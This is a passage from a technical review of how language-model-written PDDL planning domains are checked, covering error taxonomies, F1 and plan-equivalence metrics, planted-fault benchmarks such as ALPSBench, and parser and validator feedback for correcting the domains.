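| Undeclared parameter use | 26.27 | A parameter that is not in the action's signature |
| Wrong parameter | 14.62 | A type name in place of a parameter name, an undefined type, or an undefined object in the initial state or goal |
| Missing parameters | 6.66 | A type used in an action without a parameter for it, or a predicate or action with no parameters |
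| Predicate mismatch | 5.56 | Arguments that do not fit the predicate's definition, including one name used for different types |
| Wrong type form | 3.15 | A type name that is not in capitals, as the format requires |
| Missing predicate | 1.59 | A predicate without a definition |
| Duplicated predicate | 1.47 | A predicate with two definitions |
| Unusable initial state predicate | 1.47 | An initial fact whose predicate is in no action's preconditions |
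| Missing type | 0.82 | A parameter without a type, or an undefined type name |
| Object with multiple types | 0.61 | An object with two or more types |
| Wrong object name | 0.25 | An object with the same name as a type |
| Unreachable goal predicate | 0.16 | A goal predicate that is in no action's effects |
| Duplicated action | 0.08 | Two actions with the same name |
| Duplicated parameter | 0.04 | The same parameter twice in one action |

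In nearly all of these errors, a name or type does not match its declaration. The checks can also flag correct PDDL. For instance, `(handempty)` in Blocksworld has no parameters, so the program would prompt GPT-4 to reconsider it.

Two of the checks compare the actions with the problem's goal and initial facts. The check for unreachable goal predicates detects inconsistent names if the goal uses a name that no action adds. The check for unusable initial facts can also point to a missing precondition. If the initial state contains `(microwave m)` but no action requires anything to be a microwave, the heating action may lack that condition. This check misses a precondition that one action lacks if another action has it, and it would not have helped with GPT-4's Household domain, which had no `microwave` predicate. Together the two checks account for less than 2 per cent of the errors.

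Some of the suggested repairs could replace a visible fault with a hidden one. For a predicate mismatch, GPT-4 may correct the parameter, remove the literal if it is "not mandatory", or rename the predicate to suit the different type. Removing a precondition can allow the action in states where it should not apply, and renaming can leave the domain with two predicates for the same relation. Smirnov and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 chose each repair.

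After these checks, the researchers run a planner and examine preconditions that no action affects. If such a precondition is also missing from the initial state, or has a different type there, they report it as the reason an action can never happen. This check would find a `stack` action that requires `holding` in a domain where every other action uses `in-hand`. It would not find the split described at the start of this section, because `unstack` still adds `holding`.

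In Tyreworld, the hardest domain, at least three of the five runs produced files that passed every check but had no plan. One run never passed all the checks within 15 rounds, and four had an unreachable goal. In Gripper, Pizza and Logistics, every goal was reachable.

When the planner finds a plan, Smirnov and colleagues also check for actions that the plan does not use. GPT-4 wrote the actions for a particular task, so an unused action may mean that the others lack a condition that should have made it necessary. In the Blocksworld without any preconditions, the two-step plan uses only `stack`, one of four actions. On average, plans used half of the actions in Logistics and 48 per cent in Pizza. An unused action is a weak sign of an error, since a correct domain can also contain actions that a given task does not need, but it is one of the few signs that can be checked automatically when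 a domain allows actions it should rule out.

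## Comparisons of model-written actions with reference domains

Researchers can use a reference domain to look for missing preconditions without having an expert read every action. Some score each action by matching its literals against the reference version. Others check whether plans from one domain are valid in the other. Matching literals needs no planner and covers every action that parses, but the usual score is nearly the same whether an error makes an action too permissive or too restrictive. Exchanging plans can distinguish these errors, but it tests only the plans that researchers try.

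### Precision, recall and F1

Let *R* be the set of preconditions in the reference version of an action and *W* the set that the model wrote. Precision is the share of the written literals that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference literals that the model wrote:

precision = |W ∩ R| / |W|

recall = |W ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Researchers compute it separately for parameters, preconditions and effects, then average it over the actions.

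An omitted literal lowers recall and an extra literal lowers precision, but F1 combines both metrics into one score. If the reference has four preconditions and the model omits one, precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. If the model writes all four and adds a fifth, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. The F1 scores differ by only 0.03, even though the omission can lead a planner to a wrong plan and the addition can prevent it from finding any plan.

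Opposite faults can have the same score. The table shows five altered Blocksworld schemas and how each affects the earlier problem, in which c starts on a and the goal is a on b and b on c.

| Altered schema | Precision | Recall | F1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pick-up` without the precondition `(clear ?x)` | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | The shortest plan is wrong |
| `stack` with the extra precondition `(ontable ?y)` | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | No plan |
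| `unstack` without the effect `(not (handempty))` | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | The hand can hold two blocks |
| `unstack` without the effect `(clear ?y)` | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No plan |
| `stack` with the extra effect `(not (ontable ?x))` | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | No change |

Separate precision and recall figures would show whether preconditions are too strict or too loose. For effects, they would not distinguish a forgotten add effect from a forgotten delete effect, because both lower recall. Averaging across actions hides even more. If `pick-up` lacks `(clear ?x)` and the other three actions are perfect, the domain scores 0.95 on preconditions, even though the hand can pull a block out from under a tower.

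Oswald and colleagues use another measure, the action reconstruction error. According to Tantakoun and colleagues' comparison of three procedures for writing domains, it compares the predicates in the model's action with those in the original. Any count of literals that appear in only one version has the same weakness as F1 because it weights omissions and additions equally.

Some studies also compare the files as plain text, by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. This is an even weaker indicator of whether a domain works. In the comparison by Tantakoun and colleagues, domains that the models wrote in a single pass were on average 78.8 per cent similar to the reference files, but only 32.4 per cent parsed. After corrections, 87 per cent parsed, while the average similarity fell to 72.9 per cent.

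### Preconditions score lower than effects

The *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, included an early comparison of model-written preconditions and effects with those of reference actions. The *Text2World* project extended the method to many more domains. Its researchers collected 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and competitions, then filtered and manually checked them, leaving 103 domains. Six computer science graduates described these domains in English, and two senior experts checked the descriptions.

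To estimate how well models might have memorized the domains, the researchers gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of each file and had it write the rest. Its output overlapped with the real files at an average rate of 0.04, compared with 0.47 for domains from earlier studies.

DeepSeek-R1 did best of the 16 models in *Text2World*, but without corrections its F1 was below 60 per cent for both preconditions and effects. *Text2World* also reports a manual error analysis, in which most errors came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. This gives some indication, which F1 doesn't, of whether the domains were too permissive or too restrictive. But it doesn't establish that most were too permissive, because a missing effect can cause either problem.

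Tantakoun and colleagues tested nine models on about 100 of these domains, using the three procedures described in the previous section. The table shows average percentages before and after up to three rounds of correction.

| Procedure | Files that parse | F1, preconditions | F1, effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain at once | 32.4 → 87.0 | 23.1 → 57.1 | 24.7 → 60.8 |
| One action at a time (NL2PDDL) | 64.9 → 93.3 | 48.4 → 64.1 | 50.3 → 69.8 |
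| Parts of an action (Gran2Plan) | 61.1 → 92.7 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 48.5 → 70.0 |

After correction, preconditions score below effects in all 27 combinations of model and procedure. The gap ranges from 1.1 points for Mistral Medium writing one action at a time to 11.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash writing parts of actions.

Correction raises the scores by a large amount, mostly because more files parse. A file that does not parse appears to count as zero in these averages. For example, 36 per cent of GPT-4.1's uncorrected whole-domain files parsed, and its F1 for predicates, which the prompt supplied, was also 36. Dividing each score by the share of files that parse gives the average for the parsed files. For preconditions, this average falls after correction, from 71 to 66 per cent for whole domains, from 75 to 69 for single actions and from 76 to 69 for parts of actions.

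The average may have fallen because correction added files from harder domains, rather than because it damaged the actions. Files that parse at the first attempt probably come from easier domains. But the rise from 23.1 to 57.1 is not evidence that the models added missing preconditions, and a parser's error messages would not have prompted them to.

### Do descriptions leave preconditions implicit?

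In both their studies, Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that English descriptions tend to convey what an action does but leave its preconditions implicit. Their second benchmark, *ALPSBench*, allows a partial test of this because its "skeleton" descriptions contain no sentence about the action. The models receive only the action's name and parameters, a general description of the domain, and explanations of its types and predicates. The table shows the average F1 of nine models after correction, with preconditions first and effects second.

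| Procedure | Skeleton | Base | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions at once | 54.8 / 61.4 | 54.6 / 60.8 | 66.8 / 79.6 |
| One action at a time | 56.9 / 64.7 | 56.8 / 64.4 | 64.6 / 82.5 |
| One at a time, with earlier actions visible | 57.6 / 64.2 | 56.3 / 62.6 | 69.3 / 81.3 |

With skeleton descriptions, preconditions score 6.6 to 7.8 points below effects. With base descriptions, which add one sentence about what the action does, the gap is 6.2 to 7.6 points. The added sentence therefore can't be why effects score higher. An action's name might still make its effects easier to get right, since a name such as `light-fire` already indicates the result.

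The general descriptions do not obviously favour effects either. Tantakoun and colleagues print the one for Firefighter, a domain about rescuing people from a burning building, and much of it consists of restrictions. For instance, debris blocks the way, and a firefighter carrying debris has to put it down before moving. The annotators for *Text2World* also had instructions to avoid explicit references to preconditions or effects, but an ordinary sentence can still favour one of them. In one *Text2World* description, an action lets the robot move from one place to another. This implies where the robot is before and after the move, but not whether the two places have to be connected.

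The flipped descriptions point to a narrower explanation. They also list the preconditions that the action makes false, so the models learn a precondition and a delete effect from the same phrase. The gap then grows to between 12 and 17.9 points. GPT-5 mini, when it could see its earlier actions, reached 95.9 per cent for effects but only 80.6 for preconditions. What the flipped descriptions still omit are conditions that the action requires and leaves unchanged, such as a road between two places or a person's being a firefighter. These may be the hardest to recover from an account of what changes. (The flipped results appear to cover only 16 of the 24 domains, so their overall level isn't comparable with the other columns, but the gap within the column is.)

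This would fit the expert annotations discussed earlier, in which nine of the fifteen missing preconditions specified the kind of object or place an action needs. Few actions change the kind of object something is.

Part of the gap may also arise because actions tend to have fewer preconditions than effects, so each omission lowers the precondition score more. The four Blocksworld actions have 9 preconditions and 18 effects between them. `stack` has two preconditions and five effects, so one omission gives an F1 of 0.67 for its preconditions but 0.89 for its effects. If other domains have similar proportions, a model that makes equally many omissions in both lists will score lower on preconditions. This can't explain the whole gap, however, because the tally of expert annotations counts faults directly, and 34 of those concerned preconditions while only 4 concerned effects.

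### Exchanging plans

To find out what a difference between two actions does, researchers need to compare behaviour. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators (Student Abstract)*, summarise a test they call heuristic domain equivalence:

1. Take a set of problems that are solvable in the reference domain.
2. Have a planner produce plans for each problem, once with the reference domain and once with the written domain.
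3. Use a validator to replay each domain's plans in the other domain.
4. Call the domains equivalent if every plan passes.

The test is heuristic because nobody can try all possible plans. One failed plan proves that the domains differ, but they may still differ if every tested plan succeeds.

The number of plans a planner returns matters most for faults that permit invalid plans. When `pick-up` lacks the effect `(not (handempty))`, five six-step plans solve the three-block problem, and in four of them the hand holds two blocks at once. A planner that returns only one plan may return the correct one, whereas K\*, which can return the 100 shortest plans, will include all five.

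Generating many plans can also expose a fault that the shortest plan avoids. Suppose `pick-up` lacks `(clear ?x)` and the goal is only to have block b on block c. The shortest plan has two steps and is correct. One of the next shortest has four steps and is invalid in the reference domain, because it starts by lifting block a out from under c and putting it down again.

Oswald and colleagues applied the test to actions from seven models, six from the LLaMA family and one called StarCoder, in nine domains, again replacing one action at a time. If the domains were not equivalent, they recorded one of three results:

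- The planner found no plan in the new domain (23 to 59 per cent of all actions, depending on the model).
- A plan from the new domain failed in the original, which means that the new domain is too permissive (8 to 12 per cent).
- A plan from the original failed in the new domain, which means that the new domain is too restrictive (3 to 22 per cent).

The best model, LLaMA 70B, produced an equivalent domain for 28.8 per cent of the actions. The planner found no plan for another 42.5 per cent. These models are several generations old. The shares are also not a fair count of the two kinds of fault, because when an action makes every problem unsolvable, the new domain has no plan to replay, and a missing precondition in the same action goes undetected.

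### Twenty-four new domains

For *ALPSBench*, which appeared at a workshop of the planning conference ICAPS in 2026, Tantakoun and colleagues wrote 24 domains by hand. Models write all of a domain's actions from its description, and also answer questions about planted faults. The researchers avoided published domains because chatbots can now often reproduce Blocksworld in full without being given it. They also excluded known domains with new names. They intend to publish the descriptions but keep the reference files private.

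The domains have 3 to 10 actions each and fall into three groups of eight. Easy domains have a simple sequence of steps. Medium domains add features such as consumable resources, movement on a grid and deeper type hierarchies. Hard domains have conditional effects and statements about all objects of a type. The nine models were GPT-5 mini, o4-mini, o3-mini, two open models from OpenAI, two models from DeepSeek and two from Mistral, so the results are for models that are small or older by the standards of late 2026.

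The researchers tested heuristic domain equivalence on the 16 easy and medium domains, using two problems per domain and up to 100 plans from K\* for each. Most models wrote domains in which the planner could find plans, but few of the domains were equivalent to the reference domains. GPT-5 mini had the best result, 5 of 16, when it was given skeleton descriptions and wrote all the actions at once. When it wrote one action at a time and could see the earlier ones, it reached 4 of 16 with either skeleton or base descriptions.

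This standard is strict, since one failed plan among as many as 400 counts against a domain. F1 doesn't predict well whether a domain will meet it. Letting models see and revise their earlier actions raised the average F1 for preconditions with skeleton descriptions only from 56.9 to 57.6 per cent, yet it consistently produced more equivalent domains. A plausible reason is that plans depend on how actions work together, while F1 scores each action by itself.

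K\* does not support the features of the hard domains, so there the researchers used Fast Downward with four problems per domain. For each problem, they took one plan from each domain and replayed it in the other, which gives five possible results:

- **No plan:** the planner can't solve the problem with the written domain.
- **Incompatible:** each plan fails in the other domain.
- **Too restrictive:** the written domain's plan is valid in the reference domain, but the reference plan fails in the written domain.
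- **Too permissive:** the reference plan is valid in the written domain, but the written domain's plan fails in the reference domain.
- **Aligned:** both plans are valid in both domains.

The table shows the percentages for skeleton descriptions, with 32 problems per model.

| Model | No plan | Incompatible | Too restrictive | Too permissive | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 37.5 | 0 | 34.4 | 25.0 |
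| o4-mini | 25.0 | 15.6 | 0 | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| o3-mini | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0 | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 28.1 | 34.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.5 | 28.1 | 0 | 9.4 | 25.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.4 | 28.1 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 37.5 | 21.2 | 1.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

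Of the 288 results that Tantakoun and colleagues report across all models, 108 are "no plan", 61 are "incompatible" and 58 are "too permissive". These figures do not support their description of "too permissive" as the most common discrepancy. The description does hold for the five models that left at most a quarter of the problems unsolved, which together have 44 "too permissive" results, 38 "incompatible" and 33 "no plan".

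### Wrong plans behind the class names

The class sizes are not counts of faults. An overly restrictive action usually leaves the planner without a plan, and the result is then classed as "no plan". It is classed as "too restrictive" only if the planner finds a way around the restriction, as when the robot puts down its mug to open the fridge. Only three results, all from gpt-oss-20b, are in that class, and that number is a poor guide to how often the models wrote overly restrictive actions.

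An incompatible result is evidence of both kinds of fault, because the written domain allowed a plan that is invalid in the reference domain and ruled out one that is valid there. The planner returned a wrong plan in 119 results, counting the incompatible and permissive classes together. It found a plan for 180 of the 288 problems, so about two thirds of the plans it found were wrong. Judged only by the models' own files, all 180 problems would have appeared solved.

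The usual check, whether a planner finds a plan, can be misleading. By that check, GPT-5 mini did far better than o4-mini, leaving only one of 32 problems unsolved compared with eight. But both models had eight correct plans, so GPT-5 mini's higher total came entirely from incorrect plans.

Many of the 108 unsolved problems in the "no plan" class probably come from files that were never usable, rather than from over-constrained actions. Each domain had four problems, and in seven of the nine rows the number of unsolved problems is a multiple of four. This suggests that whole domains failed at once, perhaps because they didn't parse. With base descriptions, only about 70 per cent of the hard domains parsed after correction, averaged over the models.

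The researchers attribute the permissive results to missing preconditions. This is probably true of many of them, but faulty effects can also produce permissive results, and the faulty literals can be identified only by examining the schemas.

The comparison also uses only one plan in each direction. Tantakoun and colleagues ran Fast Downward with a heuristic that can overestimate the remaining distance, so it did not guarantee an optimal plan. A permissive domain looks aligned whenever the planner happens to return a plan that avoids the fault, so some of the 58 aligned results may come from faulty domains. The 32 problems per model come from only eight domains, and all four problems in a domain share its faults, so a difference of a few percentage points between models means little.

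The skeleton descriptions may matter more than any of this. A description that gives only `pickup-debris` with a person and a location doesn't specify whether the person may already be carrying someone, so a model can easily leave out that condition. If its action then differs from the reference, the difference counts as an error, although another designer might have made the same choice. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern on Logistics, where DeepSeek-R1 produced wrong plans only with the less explicit descriptions.

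However, using the one-sentence base descriptions might not have changed the results much, because the F1 scores and the best equivalence result were about the same for both description levels when models could see their earlier actions. It is still unknown how many wrong plans would remain in the hard domains if the descriptions stated every condition. *ALPSBench* has no description level that does this, since even its flipped descriptions mention only the preconditions that an action makes false.

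### A study with no wrong plans

A more recent failure analysis seems to contradict these results. In *AlgoPilot*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses among five ways of solving a problem, including Python code, mathematical optimisation and PDDL. Their tests included 446 planning problems, each run three times. For comparison, they gave the same problems to two larger models, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, with a prompt either to answer directly or to choose an approach first. The table breaks down the 1,338 runs for each.

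| Model and prompt | PDDL files missing | No plan found | Wrong plan | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, direct | 218 | 389 | 0 | 731 |
| GLM-5, approach first | 511 | 211 | 0 | 616 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, direct | 941 | 371 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, approach first | 667 | 565 | 0 | 106 |

Most of Qwen3-Coder-Next's missing files are missing because the model wrote Python instead. The planner found a plan in 1,479 runs, and Hao and colleagues counted every one of those plans as correct, so no failure came from a valid but incorrect plan.

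Whether this is a finding about the models depends on which domain file was used to check the plans. Hao and colleagues count a planning answer as correct if the plan is "valid", but do not specify the file. If they mean the model's own file, every entry in the column had to be zero, because a sound planner's plan is always valid in the file the planner was given.

The zeros make this reading the more likely one. Validating a plan in a reference domain requires matching names, which is why Huang and Zhang supplied them. The prompt in *AlgoPilot* has a template with blanks for the action names and only asks the model to be consistent between its two files. Unless the problem texts fix every name, or a program translates between the two vocabularies, some of the 1,479 plans should have failed in a reference domain simply because their names didn't match, but none did.

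The choice of problems would also have made wrong plans rarer than in *ALPSBench*. The tasks come from Blocksworld, Logistics, Depots (in which trucks and hoists move crates) and a version of Blocksworld with the names replaced. These are well-known competition domains, and a model may remember the correct schemas. The Blocksworld description also includes the rule that a block must be clear before the robot can pick it up. Familiar domains and fuller descriptions could explain a low number of wrong plans, but they are a weak explanation for finding none, because Huang and Zhang found wrong plans in Blocksworld and Logistics.

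The same uncertainty applies to the system's score. *AlgoPilot* answered 91.5 per cent of the planning problems correctly, using a small model that scored zero without help. In 112 failed runs, the planner returned no valid plan. Hao and colleagues attribute such failures to over-constrained actions, missing actions and incorrectly described changes. If the check used the model's own files, this analysis would detect over-constrained actions but not missing preconditions.

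The researchers also used the check to select training data. For each problem, they generated five solution outlines, ran each one five times, and kept those that succeeded in at least three runs. For planning problems, an outline contains the predicates, actions, initial state and goal. If success meant only that the planner found a plan with the resulting files, the procedure would have discarded outlines with over-constrained actions and kept those with missing preconditions. Replaying the stored plans in the competition domains, after matching the names, would show whether that happened.

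## Tests with deliberately planted faults

When a model writes a whole domain, researchers have to find its faults before they can count them. To avoid this, a researcher can plant a fault by changing one literal in a correct schema, then ask a model whether anything is wrong, what kind of fault it is and which literal is responsible. If the researcher deletes `(clear ?x)` from the preconditions of `pick-up`, the model should report that this precondition is missing. Because the researcher knows every answer in advance, they can compare omissions and additions directly.

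Work on the related task of repair goes back at least to *Exploring the Limitations of using Large Language Models to Fix Planning Tasks* (Gragera and Pozanco, 2023). *ALPSBench* includes a larger set of planted faults.

### The diagnosis questions in *ALPSBench*

Tantakoun and colleagues used their eight medium domains for a set of 360 questions. They altered actions in three ways:

- They added a literal that does not belong in the preconditions, add effects or delete effects.
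- They deleted a literal from the preconditions or effects.
- They "flipped" a precondition by adding its opposite to the effects. A driving action that requires a road would then also destroy the road.

Each prompt contains an English description of the domain and the action, the rest of the domain in PDDL, and the action itself, which is sometimes unaltered. Each of the 120 problems appears in three formats: a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice question with "no mistakes" among the options, and an open question whose answer is a literal or "none". The published percentages imply that each format has 32 questions about additions, 32 about omissions, 16 about flips and 40 that do not specify a kind of fault.

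The nine models from the domain-writing tests answered the questions without examples and then with two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, without and then with examples.

| Format | Added literal | Deleted literal | Flipped literal | General question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.0 → 83.7 | 70.5 → 75.0 | 85.4 → 86.1 | 76.7 → 69.4 |
| Multiple choice | 69.8 → 72.6 | 75.3 → 78.5 | 68.1 → 71.5 | 62.5 → 63.6 |
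| Name the literal | 54.9 → 54.8 | 44.5 → 54.2 | 53.7 → 62.4 | 58.3 → 63.6 |

Omitting or adding an effect can be either a permissive or a restrictive fault. The averages combine preconditions with effects, so they don't show whether models overlook permissive faults more often than restrictive ones.

### Are omissions harder to find?

Tantakoun and colleagues write that models are consistently least accurate on omissions (deleted literals) in all formats. Their averages support this for yes-or-no questions without examples, where models scored 12.5 points lower on omissions than on additions, and for naming the literal, where the gap was 10.4 points. In multiple choice, however, models scored 5.5 points higher on omissions than on additions. Six of the nine models did better on omissions in this format, two did equally well on both, and one did worse.

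Even the naming gap depends on the model and on whether it is given examples. Without examples, the models gave 158 correct answers about additions and 128 about omissions, out of 288 each. The two gpt-oss models and the two Mistral models account for 27 of the 30 answers in that gap, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had no gap at all. With examples, the totals were 158 for additions and 156 for omissions.

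From naming to multiple choice, the score for omissions rises by 31 points, while the score for additions rises by only 15. One likely reason is that a missing literal has more candidates than an extra one. If `stack` has the extra precondition `(ontable ?y)`, the wrong literal is one of three preconditions in the schema. If `stack` instead lacks `(clear ?y)`, only `(holding ?x)` is left, and the missing literal could be any of the ten other positive literals that the domain's predicates and the action's two parameters allow. A multiple-choice question shows the model the missing literal, so the model only has to recognise that the action needs it.

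The yes-or-no questions are also worded differently. For additions, the question is whether the action includes something "that would prevent it from being executed". For omissions, it is whether the action is missing something that would prevent it from being executed *incorrectly*, which is harder to follow. The question about additions also fits preconditions better than effects, since an extra effect does not stop the action that has it. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording rather than the faults.

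### False alarms and misses

A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about omissions can mean two things. The model may have overlooked a missing literal, or it may have reported one in a correct action. Tantakoun and colleagues publish the totals for all yes-or-no questions, here without examples:

| | Model reports a fault | Model reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Action is faulty | 382 | 50 |
| Action is correct | 189 | 459 |

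Without examples, the models raised a false alarm for 189 of 648 correct actions (29.2 per cent) and missed 50 of 432 faults (11.6 per cent). With examples, the rates were 30.2 and 12.3 per cent. The paper gives lower false alarm rates, such as 17.5 per cent without examples, because it divides by all 1,080 answers instead of by the number of correct actions.

These rates depend on how the researchers coded the answers. In the 40 general questions, "yes" means that the action is correct. If they counted every "yes" as a report of a fault, the false alarms and misses from those questions are swapped. Whichever coding they used, at most 50 of the models' 155 wrong answers to the other 80 questions can be misses, so at least 105 were false alarms.

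On omissions alone, the models gave 85 wrong answers. Even if every miss in the whole set concerned an omission, at least 35 of these must be false alarms, in which a model agreed that something was missing when nothing was. False alarms therefore lower the score of 70.5 per cent, so it is not the share of missing literals that the models found. The naming score has the same ambiguity, because it also counts "none" as the right answer for a correct action.

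False alarms matter more when most actions are correct. In a domain with ten actions, one of them faulty, a reviewer with these rates would on average find 0.9 real faults and raise 2.6 false alarms. Acting on every report would add preconditions that the actions do not need.

In *LLMs for AI Planning*, a 2024 master's thesis from Stuttgart, Patil took sample faults for the prompts from a collection of deliberately flawed planning models. But Patil then had GPT-4 rewrite competition domains in which an editor called PDDL Studio had reported errors, so the thesis has no detection rate for planted faults. It does show what GPT-4 treated as a fault in Movie, a small competition domain about rewinding a film and getting snacks.

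GPT-4 flagged the actions for getting snacks because they had no preconditions. The action for rewinding the film had none either, and GPT-4's rewritten file added one requiring the counter to be at two hours. The new action is therefore impossible if the counter starts at any other value, although the original was possible. PDDL Studio's error count for the domain still fell from 15 to 0.

One of the sample faults in Patil's prompt is not a real fault. Patil describes `(at ?vehicle ?loc)` as an undefined predicate, but the domain declares `(at ?obj ?loc)` without types, so a vehicle can be the first argument. GPT-4's output also described this as an error.

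### Questions that do not name the kind of fault

Most of the *ALPSBench* questions specify what kind of fault to look for, which is a strong hint that someone reviewing a new domain doesn't have. Tantakoun and colleagues say in their abstract that performance falls significantly with less specific questions, but this too depends on the format. Without examples, the score on general questions is 9 points lower than on specific ones in multiple choice, 2 points lower in yes-or-no form, and 8 points higher when the model has to name the literal. The comparison is rough because the general questions may include a different share of faulty actions.

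The general naming questions are the most realistic part of the test. The model must decide whether there is a fault, classify it as a missing or added precondition or effect, and give the exact literal. Without examples, o4-mini got all three right in 30 of 40 cases, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 in 29, and Mixtral 8x7B in 5.

### Newer models

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested more recent models on 12 competition domains with randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. In one of their two conditions, the model sees only the faulty domain, without an English description or any plans. It must infer from the names what each action should do, then propose repairs that each add or remove one literal. The researchers score the proposals by precision and recall against the repairs that would undo the planted faults. The table shows averages at each model's default setting.

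| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

gpt-oss-120b was among the better models in *ALPSBench*, so the results from that benchmark probably understate what the best models of 2026 can do. More reasoning did not always help. At its highest setting, GLM 5.2 improved slightly, to an F1 of 0.87. DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired more of the faults, with recall rising from 0.76 to 0.89, but its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.61 because it also proposed many more unnecessary changes.

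The high precision does not show that newer models would leave a correct domain alone, because the test uses only faulty domains and the prompt identifies them as faulty. The domains are also well known from planning competitions, so a model may recall the original schema instead of working out an action's preconditions and effects. Each model ran only once per domain, and the averages do not separate omissions from additions, so it is unclear whether omissions remain harder for these models.

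### Planted faults and a model's own faults

A planted omission is easier to find because the rest of the domain is intact. If `pick-up` lacks the precondition `(clear ?x)`, it still deletes `(clear ?x)`, and `unstack` still requires a block to be clear before the hand lifts it. The domain also always has a predicate for the removed literal, because the literal comes from a correct schema. Removing one literal from a finished domain rarely produces an omission like the one in GPT-4's household domain, which had no predicate for the microwave that its heating action should have required.

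Planted additions have a similar problem. A literal added at random may make no sense in the action, whereas the extra preconditions that models write tend to sound reasonable. GPT-4, for example, required a surface to be flat before the robot could wipe it. A reviewer may easily catch the random additions and still accept the model's.

Models also make several faults at once, and these can depend on each other, as in GPT-4's action for unfastening a hub. *Text2World* reports that nearly 10 per cent of the cases in its error analysis combined missing parts with redundant ones. The *ALPSBench* questions have one altered literal per action and leave all other actions correct, so they don't test how well a model handles such combinations.

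Finally, a random change does not always affect plans. Adding `(not (ontable ?x))` to the effects of `stack`, for instance, is harmless. Tantakoun and colleagues define an added literal as syntactically valid and new to the action, so it may not affect any plan. A model that accepts a harmless addition would still be marked wrong.

A small experiment in *Text2World* avoids these problems by using faults that a model made itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the domains, and human annotators and a language model then independently judged whether each one contained semantic errors. The paper identifies the judging model only as "the LLM", so it may also have been Claude. The judge's prompt contained the English description and the whole PDDL domain, with instructions to check the predicates, parameters, preconditions, effects and agreement with the description. The first of the prompt's three example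 errors was a missing precondition that allowed a locked door to be opened without holding a key.

The judge agreed with the annotators on 55.0 per cent of the domains, close to chance. Its recall was 45.0 per cent, so it missed more than half of the faulty domains, and its precision was 56.2 per cent. The number of domains isn't stated, but the figures would fit 40, half of them faulty. In that case, the judge found 9 of the 20 faulty domains and wrongly flagged 7 of the 20 correct ones. With only 40 domains, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent.

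False alarms were the main problem in *ALPSBench*, whereas the judge in *Text2World* missed more faults than it falsely reported. Whether the faults were planted or made by a model is only one possible reason for this difference. The *Text2World* judge also had to review a whole domain instead of one action, without being told what kind of fault to look for, and the experiment was run by early 2025 at the latest. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would have to test the same model on planted and model-made faults in the same format, for instance by taking model-written actions that experts had corrected and restoring one error at a time.

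## Which feedback removes which faults

Correction experiments mostly use faults that models made themselves. A model writes a domain, a program or person comments on it, the model revises it, and the researchers measure the improvement. If a fault regularly disappears, the feedback probably contained some sign of it, although a model can also remove a fault by chance while rewriting the file for another reason.

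Parsers and planners need only the PDDL files that the language model wrote. Test plans must be written by someone who knows which plans should work, and a simulator requires someone to have already described the world in code.

### Parser messages

Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, tried several ways of improving the PDDL that Qwen-3 32B, a mid-sized open model, wrote for Blocksworld and Logistics problems. In one, the model revised its files using the planner's error message, and in another it also received feedback from a plan validator. The best procedure cut syntax errors in Blocksworld by 97 per cent and semantic errors by 47 per cent.

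The second figure measures failed problems rather than wrong literals. Kagitha and colleagues call a result semantically correct if the planner finds a plan and VAL accepts it under the reference files. A missing precondition, a wrong goal, an unsolvable domain and a file that doesn't parse all count equally as failures, so some of the 47 per cent may come from repaired syntax. The plainest prompt gave correct plans for 7 per cent of the Blocksworld problems, and a prompt that explained PDDL gave 23 per cent. The best procedure reached about 51 or 59 per cent, depending on which of these prompts was the starting point.

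One experiment removed all syntax errors by restricting a related model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, to text that fits the grammar of PDDL, but 98 per cent of the results had semantic errors. Kagitha and colleagues suspect that the restriction itself made the content worse, so the figure doesn't show how many semantic errors the model would otherwise have made.

The syntax errors that Qwen-3 32B corrected were mostly unbalanced parentheses and undefined symbols. In one example, `unstack` refers to a second block that is not among its parameters, and the revised action adds it as a parameter. In Logistics, messages about syntax alone raised the number of correct plans as much as planner and validator feedback together, so many of the failed files probably had only syntax errors.

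Feedback may also add less than the improvement suggests. Three rounds of revision with planner and validator feedback did about as well as four independent attempts, when a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. But picking out the correct attempt requires the reference files.

Parser messages take almost no effort to produce and require no knowledge of the task. Type errors tend to remain after this feedback, as Tantakoun and colleagues found, and the parser does not report a missing precondition.

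### Planner results

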